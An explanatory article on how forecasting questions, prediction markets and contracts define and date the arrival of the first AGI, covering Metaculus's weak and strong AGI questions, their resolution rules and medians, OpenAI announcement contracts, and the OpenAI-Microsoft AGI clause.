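# When is the first AGI "built"? How forecasting questions date it, and whether the public date can come first

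## What does a question about the first AGI ask, and how is it settled?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work. Forecasts of when the first one will exist are answers to specific written questions in surveys, prediction markets and forecasting websites. The wording of each question determines which event counts as the arrival of AGI, who decides that it has happened, and which date is recorded as the answer. Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2032" may therefore be forecasting different events if they answered different questions.

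### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's probabilities for future events, combines them, and scores each person once the outcome is known. Metaculus hosts the best-known questions about the date of AGI. Its users state their probabilities directly instead of trading on them as they would in a prediction market. The site publishes a community prediction, the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. If three people put an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, the unweighted median is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, midway between the other two. Good Judgment Open works similarly, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also distinguishes the site from prediction markets.

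In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in an outcome. If a share pays one dollar when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 45% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Prediction markets have trouble with distant events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers, points out that traders' money stays tied up until the question resolves, and that a wealthy participant can move the price where few people trade. Metaculus users don't put money into shares, but they too may wait many years for a score.

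### From draft to resolution

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that specify what must happen for it to be settled, and how. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, explain how borderline cases will be settled, and name a second source of information in case the first disappears. They also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One of the site's examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, since nobody has said how to tell one type of AI goal from another. "When will AGI arrive?" has the same defect because it does not specify how to tell whether a system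 is AGI.

After review, the question opens, and users can enter and revise forecasts until the close date. The author also gives a non-binding resolution date, which is often just a guess at when the outcome will be clear. None of these administrative dates is the answer to a question about when something will happen.

The resolver is the person, panel, company or voting procedure that decides whether the criteria are met. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve public questions, except for a few very important ones, for which the site appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group named in the criteria. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. A ruling on whether a system has human-level ability across most cognitive work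 would need that exemption. Manifold, a prediction market, normally leaves the decision to the market's creator, but its guidance lets moderators step in when the creator is inactive or does not reply within a day.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators follow the text of the criteria, and a question's background section cannot override it. Sometimes the text gives no answer, and a question that nobody can settle fairly may be annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has reserved annulment for cases where the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts themselves remain in doubt. Nobody receives a score in either case.

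### Date questions, deadline questions and the median

A deadline question is a yes-or-no question on whether an event happens before a stated day, such as "Will X happen before 1 January 2030?" The forecast is a single probability. A date question is one whose answer is a date ("When will X happen?"), and the forecast is a probability distribution over time. Here is an invented one:

| Period | Probability that the event falls here | Running total |
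|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 20% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%. The total is 40% at the end of 2029 and 60% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, and in the middle of that year if the probability is spread evenly over it. On Metaculus, each forecaster draws a curve of this kind and the site combines them. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.

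A headline of "mid-2030" leaves out most of the table, which also gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 20% chance of none before 2036. The median would stay at mid-2030 whether that 20% was placed in 2040, in 2140 or at "never". Metaculus handles such outcomes with an open upper bound, which lets a question resolve as later than the end of its range. A question on the first flight of a SpaceX Super Heavy booster resolved that way after 29 March 2022, the last day of its range, passed without a launch.

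One date forecast answers many deadline questions. In the table, the event has a 40% chance of happening before 1 January 2030 and a 60% chance of happening before 1 January 2031. A deadline question provides only one such probability, which identifies the median date only if it is 50%.

### Why "AGI" needs a stated threshold

All of this assumes an event that a resolver can recognise. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and finds that the company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a different test, which is whether a system can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI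 Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). He still required the full range of human cognitive abilities in February 2026, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported from a summit in New Delhi.

The Hassabis test is stricter on breadth, because "any" leaves almost no room for the gaps that "most" allows. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but could not retain what it had learned the month before might pass the charter test and fail his. But a system that did every cognitive task about as well as an ordinary person, and no better, would pass his test and fail the charter's. It would not outperform people, and it could not lay bricks or lift a patient, which are also economically valuable work. Either test could therefore be passed first, so a forecaster cannot convert a date for one into a date for the other by adding a few years.

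A third approach leaves out the economy. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues test for cognitive abilities that well-educated people commonly have, and they say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% by that measure.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It could be certified under definitions based on task performance, but was not certified under those based on a scale of capability levels, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills.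 Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, with no independent check, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution.

A resolver needs more than a definition to settle the question. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess the charter definition, because an evaluator would have to test a system against an ever-growing set of tasks. The word "most" is also ambiguous. It could refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid, and a system could pass one of these counts and fail another. Question writers therefore substitute something narrower that an outsider can check, as in the best-known Metaculus questions. Sarma and colleagues argue that a narrower target is easier to hit, so platform forecasts probably come out earlier than surveys that use broader definitions.

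### Four dates for one system

Suppose that everyone accepts the threshold. In March 2030 an invented laboratory, Larkfield, finishes training a system that meets it, though nobody has checked yet. In June, internal tests convince the company that the system qualifies. In November, Larkfield announces the system and publishes enough evidence to persuade outsiders. In January 2031, the resolver of a forecasting question rules that the criteria have been met.

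March is the development date, when a system that meets the definition first exists, whether or not anyone knows it. June is the recognition date, when its builder first has good evidence that the system meets the definition. November is the public date, when the public first has good evidence that such a system exists. The recorded date is the one the resolver enters as the answer. It need not be January, because a resolver can rule in one month and enter a different one.

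In ordinary English, the first AGI was built in March, when training ended, just as a bridge is built when the work ends and not when an inspector signs for it. (Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used similar language in September 2026 when he spoke of people looking back and asking when AGI "was created".) But March is also the month with the least evidence, because nobody ran the tests then. We can only infer from the June tests that if the company tested the same system, unchanged, it presumably had the same abilities in March. That inference fails if engineers kept training the system in April, or if it passed only with software tools that they attached in May. March could also be too late, because a copy saved in February, before training ended, might already have been able to pass.

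The criteria can remove some of the doubt by naming the event they mean:

| Wording of the question | Month it points to |
|---|---|
| When will a system that meets the threshold first exist? | March 2030 |
| When will a developer first hold test results showing that its system meets the threshold? | June 2030 |
| When will a developer first publish convincing evidence of such a system? | November 2030 |
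| When will the panel first declare that such a system exists? | January 2031 |

Many authors word their questions more vaguely, and then the platform's rules decide. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions assumes that a question tracks the true answer, not a source's announcement of it, unless the author stresses otherwise. Its general rules say that a "when" question resolves to the time the criteria were met, even if the decision comes later. Both rules point to March. But the resolver is deciding in January and has only what Larkfield has chosen to release. If the company publishes dated test records, the resolver can enter June or infer March. If it publishes only the finished system, November may be the earliest month an outsider can defend, and the question may resolve to November even though it asks when the system first existed.

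The same gap can turn a yes into a no on a deadline question such as "Will AGI exist before 1 July 2030?" The answer is yes by either the development date or the recognition date, but outsiders have no sign of the system on 1 July, so a resolver who rules that week will enter no. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the first ruling turns out to have been wrong "given the information available at the time". Read strictly, that rule would not help here, because the ruling was reasonable given what outsiders knew in July. A question author who wants the November evidence to count should state in the criteria that such evidence will lead to re-resolution.

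### What the word "first" adds

Larkfield's evidence can show that its system meets the threshold, but not that it was the first to do so, because that depends on what every other laboratory in the world had already built, including those that publish nothing.

Suppose that in May 2031 a second invented company, Calder, releases dated records of a system it had kept private, which passed the same tests in January 2030. The system previously accepted as the first AGI loses that title, and the development date of the first AGI moves back from March 2030 to January 2030 or earlier. The public date stays at November 2030, when the public first had good evidence that any such system existed. Disclosures of this kind can only make the development date earlier, and another is always possible, so a resolver who wants to settle the question has to choose a day to stop looking.

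The question may have no valid resolution if it opened in February 2030, because Calder's system already existed by then. Metaculus had a smaller version of this problem with a question about whether Facebook would implement a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The administrators read the question as being about the first such feature. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, which the question's author had not known, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Anyone who looked for that feature could find it, but a system inside a private laboratory is much harder to find, so forecasters could spend years predicting the date of something that had already happened.

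## What do the two best-known date questions require?

Metaculus opened its two best-known AGI questions in 2020. Question 3479, from January, is about "weakly general" AI. Question 5121, from August, is about "general" AI and has stricter requirements. Each requires a single system to be capable of four specific tasks, rather than leaving the resolver to judge whether it has human-level ability across most cognitive work.

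The original version of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the name AGI, without "weak", for the same four tasks. News coverage can easily blur the difference between the weak and strong questions. The Decoder's July 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* took its headline from the weak question, while the strong question's median at the time was October 2031.

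### The weak question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. One is to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The test must be of the kind a chatbot would have to pass to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that last ran in 2019 and never awarded that medal. The criteria don't specify the test's length, number of judges or pass mark. Metaculus administrators later explained that they had in mind an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

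Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the article calls the test a weak Turing test and says that independent confirmation varies by task. Nobody appears to have tested a recent system in a Loebner-style contest with the informed, hostile judges that the administrators described.

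The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with pronouns that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The ladder would not fit in the van because it was too long", the word "it" means the ladder. If the last word were "short", "it" would mean the van. Mollick credited GPT-3, a model from 2020, with this task and cited no newer result. The criteria give Winogrande, a larger and harder set, as an example of a robust version, so a score on the original challenge might not be enough. An unsure resolver could run Winogrande for little money.

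The mathematics task comes from the SAT, an admissions test for American universities. The system has to match the 75th percentile of human students, which meant a score of 600 in 2016, working from images of the exam pages. Mollick counted GPT-4 as having passed, and Blockchain.News puts that model in the 90th percentile. But the criteria also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and doubted that any developer would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. By 2025 some forecasters were quoting the condition without the ten-exam limit, so Metaculus may have dropped the limit. GPT-4 probably met the condition in 2023 if the limit doesn't apply, but no published result clearly meets it if the limit does.

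The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a pyramid. It is difficult for learning systems because the score rarely changes, and a player may need many correct moves in a row to earn any points. The system has to learn the game from the screen image, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play (100 hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second).

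*TopoExplore* (2026) compared a new exploration method with Go-Explore, an older one that records the places it has reached and resumes exploring from them. In 50 matched pairs of runs, Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms 62% of the time and the new method 60%. Successful runs took a median of 42 million frames with Go-Explore and 43 million with the new method. If each frame is one refresh of the screen, that is 195 to 200 hours, about twice the allowance, although the fastest runs may have stayed within it.

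*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent closer to what the criteria describe because it learns from the screen in a single stream of play. It achieved the best results of any such agent on a set of ten hard Atari games, and *Montezuma's Revenge* was among the games where it gained the most. But a player can complete that game's first level by visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. An agent that learns to maximise its score has little reason to visit the other nine, so a record score would not show that it had met the condition.

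Both are specialised game-playing programs. No developer appears to have published a run in which a general-purpose model explores all 24 rooms within the time limit, though some model may well be able to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a test that puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a new game, but not that it can time jumps over moving obstacles, as the 24-room game requires.

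### The strong question

The tasks in question 5121 only have to be possible for "at least some humans". Few individuals could do all four, so in this respect the question requires more than an ordinary person can do.

Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the participants can send one another text, images and audio. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. One success is enough if the Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to match this description. Even on Mollick's account, GPT-4.5's result corresponds to the weak question's version of the test. Failing would not necessarily show a lack of ability in other areas because, as a trader on Manifold pointed out, a very capable system might be unconvincing when it pretends to be human.

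The robotics task is to autonomously assemble a one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The system receives suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people. Again, a single demonstration is enough. There seems to be no published demonstration of this or of anything clearly equivalent.

The criteria test broad question answering with a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The older text, copied into Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question, requires 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject. The newer text, in the March 2026 copy held by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average. OpenAI reported a score of just over 90% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, which probably meets the newer requirement.

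The coding task uses APPS, another set of problems from Hendrycks and colleagues. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems. Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case. Leading developers now mostly report results on newer coding tests, and recent APPS scores are hard to find. Current systems may be well past the threshold, but a resolver would need someone to test them on APPS.

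Question 5121 opened on 23 August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues released the 57-subject set in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, so Metaculus must have written both conditions in their present form after forecasting began. The earliest forecasters were answering a somewhat different question under the same number. People also disagree about whether the present tasks amount to AGI. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that the tasks are too weak at 76%.

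### One unified system

Both questions require a single system that is integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs assembled to pass the four tasks. Wayfarer could not qualify by itself because it cannot hold a conversation or sit an exam. A chatbot that handed the controls to Wayfarer whenever an Atari screen appeared would closely resemble such a bundle.

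Other cases are harder to classify, such as a language model that writes its own program to play the game, or one that directs a robot whose movements depend on a separately trained network. The strong question allows for "appropriate actuators", which covers the robot's arms and motors but may not cover the software that controls them.

Even without a second AI model, the surrounding software can greatly change a system's score. ARC Prize gave Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, but the score was 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests. If results on *Montezuma's Revenge* varied as much, a resolver would have to decide whether the software counted as part of the system. Traders on Manifold disagreed about unification too. One cited it as a reason to bet against weak AGI by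 the end of 2025, and another called it "somewhat subjective".

### Too hard, or never tried

An unresolved question is little evidence that no system could pass. The weak question might stay open simply because the Loebner contest has ended, developers do not keep SAT papers out of their training data, and no company gains much by having its best model play a 1984 video game.

Traders on Manifold noticed this problem early. One asked what would happen if nobody ran the Loebner-type test and experts disagreed about whether a system would pass it. The market's creator replied that he would resolve the market to yes if he thought the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He also said he basically expected weak AGI to arrive in time, but was betting on no because he doubted the experts would recognise it. Another trader claimed that AI had already completed every task except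 the Turing test and unification. Someone replied that nobody had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required standard.

That disagreement is partly about ability. The specialised methods in *TopoExplore* usually exceeded the time limit, and a general model might too. The SAT limit is different because a system could score 800 and still violate it.

In the strong question, building the model car is the task most likely to still be too hard. A company whose robot could build a detailed scale model from a printed guide would have good reason to film it. The APPS score is missing because developers have moved on to other tests. A two-hour Turing test may also be too hard, but nobody can say with confidence how a current system would do, and running one would require judges, human participants and a lot of organisation.

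### "Devised, tested, and publicly announced"

The titles of both questions now end with these words. The criteria concern an existing system, although "devised" could mean only designed on paper. "Tested" also differs from its ordinary meaning. A direct demonstration can settle either question, but so can a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can do the tasks. A company could therefore resolve the strong question without building the car, if the resolver found its statement credible.

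The recorded date for "publicly announced" is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities. The phrase suggests a deliberate act by the developer, but the rule does not specify who has to write the report. Whether the system qualifies can be decided later.

Larkfield, the invented laboratory, finished its system in March 2030 and announced it in November, so the recorded date under this rule is in November. If a newspaper had obtained the company's internal test results and accurately described the system in August, the date would be in August. Calder's older system would not change the date, because Calder kept it secret until May 2031, after Larkfield's system had been described publicly. A system that nobody ever describes in public has no effect on either question, however early it was built.

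This rule avoids the endless search for an earlier secret system, but it leaves the date unclear when a system's capabilities are discovered after its release. If a company releases a model in 2027, and an outsider discovers in 2029 that it can do all four tasks, a resolver could defend either year, because the company described the system in 2027 but not those capabilities.

The title of the weak question originally ended with "publicly known of". By January 2023, Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) gave the title with "publicly announced" instead. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy of the full text, has the older wording in its heading and the newer wording in the question itself. The weak question's web address also kept the older wording, as did a forecasting tournament that reused most of the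 strong criteria. The body of the original text used a third wording and asked when AGI would be "first developed and demonstrated".

Metaculus therefore made the change between January 2020 and January 2023. It does not appear to have published a reason, but "announced" may be easier to date than "known of". The change made little difference because the original text and the later copy have the same rule for the recorded date.

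### The medians and why they moved

According to The Decoder, the weak median was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in mid-2022 and January 2026 in July 2023. The strong median fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 over the last year of that period. For 2025 and 2026, there are dated copies of both Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and of pages that list or quote their forecasts.

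| Date of copy | Weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 24 December 2025 | – | May 2033 | Manifold |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
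| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

In the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026, the weak median moved ten months later, so it stayed about two years away. The passage of time can produce this pattern without any loss of confidence. Suppose forecasters give the event a 29% chance of happening in each year, given that it has not happened before then. The chance that it doesn't happen within two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median stays two years away for as long as the event hasn't happened.

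The actual forecasts were less regular, but they allow a rough test. On 31 August 2025, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three-quarters before 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, about 34% of it fell before 20 June 2026, when the question was still unresolved. Half of the remaining 66% is 33%, so the new median would be at the old 67% mark, in May 2029. Putting more of the probability near the start of the 2027–2030 interval moves the new median to around the end of 2028. The actual median on 20 June 2026 was 23 June 2028, earlier than either estimate. Forecasters had therefore moved towards earlier dates on balance, or they had left some probability on dates that had passed.

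New, sceptical forecasters are a less likely explanation, because the number of forecasters only rose from 1,674 to about 1,700 over the same period. The lack of formal tests may explain why so much probability remained in later years. In a copy from November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave 29 April 2026 as the estimated date for an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes. Only 62 people had forecast on it, and learning to play may not mean finding all 24 rooms. Still, the median for the weak question was a year and a half later, which suggests that forecasters expected something other than the game to cause the delay.

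By October 2026, the weak median had dropped to September 2027. But the lower quartile in that copy is 23 September 2026, so forecasters had at least a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed, even though the question was still open. Some may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have chosen past dates on purpose, because the recorded date can be earlier than the decision. For example, a forecaster who thinks the resolver will eventually accept Astra should put probability on September 2026. Without the expired quarter, the median falls in the second half of 2028, again about two years ahead.

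The strong question does not have this complication, because its lower quartile in the October copy is 26 March 2028. In three months its median moved earlier by almost two years, so those forecasters did change their minds. In 2025 the median had moved later, from April 2030 to June 2033 in eight months, which is much more than the passage of time can explain. The timing of the more recent shift fits Astra's release, but the copies do not include the forecasters' reasons.

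### Does the strong question end in 2199 or 2080?

In August 2025, the closing date of question 5121 was 24 December 2199, and Metaculus showed 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026 has a chart that runs from 2020 to 2079. The chart alone does not establish that Metaculus changed the closing date to about 2080, because a chart's axis, the range of dates open to forecasters and the day on which forecasting closes can all differ.

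If Metaculus shortened the range and kept the upper bound open, the median would not change, but forecasters could no longer distinguish 2090 from 2190. The share beyond the bound would probably exceed 1.4%, because it would then include the years from 2080 to 2199.

A closed upper bound would put all the probability before 2080. Suppose forecasters had put 10% after 2080, and Metaculus removed that 10% and scaled up the rest. The new median would be the old 45th percentile. Based on the October 2026 quartiles, the headline date would move from November 2030 to around May 2030, even if no forecaster changed their mind.

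## Who decides that AGI exists?

The two Metaculus questions depend on four tasks, so nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI. Other questions use the word "AGI" and leave that decision to the company that builds the system, a panel of experts, or whoever grades the system on a fixed set of tests. These judges can reach opposite answers about the same system on the same day. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought the company had reached AGI. His statement would have met the criteria of one earlier prediction market but probably doesn't meet those of the larger ones.

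### The builder's announcement

Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, has a contract that depends on what OpenAI announces. For the latest deadline, it resolves to yes "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet can trade the contract. OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome.

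The title of that page suggests a contract about achieving AGI, but the American regulator's record, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists Kalshi's product under a more accurate name, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Yes shares would pay a dollar each if OpenAI announced AGI, even if every outside expert disagreed, and nothing if it built AGI and kept it secret.

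Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, has a similar contract with a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to the rule reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, Yes shares pay out if OpenAI or its "official representative" announces that the company has built AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

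Those two sources could disagree. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that grades the wording of such contracts, notes that the rule has no tie-break. Polymarket settles the contract through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else disputes it. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputes.

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, describes how such a disagreement arose over Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. Traders had bet more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting pointed to different winners. In another case, a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit first resolved to yes,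 then flipped to no after UMA token holders disputed the result, although the BBC and others had described his outfit as a suit. If people can argue about a suit, they can certainly argue about whether a company has announced AGI.

A contract on OpenAI alone also doesn't cover the case where another company develops AGI first. On a Metaculus question about who will develop the first AGI, 78 forecasters gave OpenAI a 21.6% chance, behind Alphabet at 33.1% and Anthropic at 26.4%. Kalshi has a second contract that covers any company and depends on whether one "officially announces" AGI.

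Metaculus also asked a broad version, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which drew 107 forecasters. It resolved to no because no major lab made a qualifying claim that year. It would also have resolved to no if a lab had finished an AGI in the summer of 2025 and told nobody.

The prices on these contracts are therefore forecasts of corporate statements. In April 2026, Solflare showed a 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. At about the same time, the median forecast for Metaculus's strong question was September 2032, even though that question counts a system from any company.

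The simplest explanation for the gap is that traders expected OpenAI to apply an easier standard than the four Metaculus tasks, or to announce AGI before any system met the definition. Part of the gap may also exist because the two groups are different people and the price of a share that pays out in 2030 is only a rough guide to probability.

None of the announcement rules specifies a threshold, so the company can choose its own. Reporters who covered Brockman's briefing gave different versions of OpenAI's definition. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, quoted the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that OpenAI had once required a system to do all such work at least as well as people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave the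 definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A resolver for an announcement contract does not need to choose between these definitions, so the contract is easy to settle but the answer is less informative.

People who know in advance what the company will announce could also bet on it. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bars three groups from trading a contract: employees of the organisation that supplies the answer, anyone with important non-public information, and anyone able to influence the outcome. OpenAI's senior staff belong to all three. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew reported for The Information, a technology news site, that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Polymarket's AGI contract had attracted far less, $78,000 in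 total by June 2026, which is not enough to make a company announce AGI for the sake of a bet.

### An expert panel: the OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, much more money depended on the same question. Under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for such a clause, so the parties needed someone to decide when AGI had been achieved. According to OpenAI's page about its corporate structure, as quoted in the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, that decision belonged to OpenAI's own board.

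The companies agreed on a firmer test in 2023 but did not publish it. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test measures earning power. A company might pass it with a very popular product that could do only a few things, or fail it with a fully general system that cost too much to run. Accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check intelligence, but the rule still left room for dispute because it required only that a system be able to generate $100 billion. If the system had not yet done so, somebody would have to accept a projection.

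In October 2025 the companies replaced the process with one in which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them, what evidence they would see, which definition of AGI they would apply or how long they could take.

Because OpenAI had to declare AGI first, the panel could reject a false declaration but could not act if OpenAI declared nothing. Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory whose tests showed in June 2030 that it had built an AGI, had signed the same contract. If Larkfield declared nothing, the panel would never meet, and AGI would not exist under the contract. (The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its surveys by asking whether most of its own panel will agree that AGI exists.) If Larkfield declared AGI in November 2030 and the panel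 agreed in January 2031, the payments that depended on verification would stop in January, and nobody would need to work out when the system first existed.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were still unchanged. They amended the agreement two months later, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of new terms on 27 April. Neither version mentions AGI or the panel, so the only way to find out whether the panel still exists is to compare the October terms that depended on AGI with the April terms.

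| What depended on AGI in October 2025 | Terms announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, until the panel verified AGI | Payments continue through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, until AGI | Licence to models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud, until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud |
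| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No stated change |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before a declaration | No stated change |

The panel no longer has anything to decide under the first three rows, but it might under the last two. If those terms still apply, a declaration of AGI could cut off Microsoft's access to research methods a few years early.

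Willison takes the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the clause has ended, and cites The Verge, a technology news site, for the same conclusion. Brockman's remarks in September support this reading. According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, he said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Taken literally, that also covers the research methods and the computing limits. So the panel has probably lost its function, although neither company's April statement abolishes it. The panel never had anything to verify, because OpenAI had not formally declared AGI.

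A forecasting question that relies on a private contract can suddenly lose its means of resolution if the contract changes. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* includes an option on whether OpenAI will announce AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". Traders put the probability at 24%. If the agreement no longer specifies such a manner, the option can only resolve to no, and people who bet on yes will lose because the contract was renegotiated.

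### A score out of 100

The same Manifold market uses a test score in place of a company's or panel's judgment. The score is the AGI Score from *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The market treats AGI as released on the first day that a system scoring above 95% is available to customers outside the company that developed it. Hendrycks and colleagues or a credible third party must score the system and announce the result within six months of its release.

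The score covers ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving memories accurately
- processing images
- processing sound
- speed at simple mental tasks

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, so a system must lose fewer than five points in total to score above 95. A system that could not store new memories after its training would get no points for that ability and could score at most 90.

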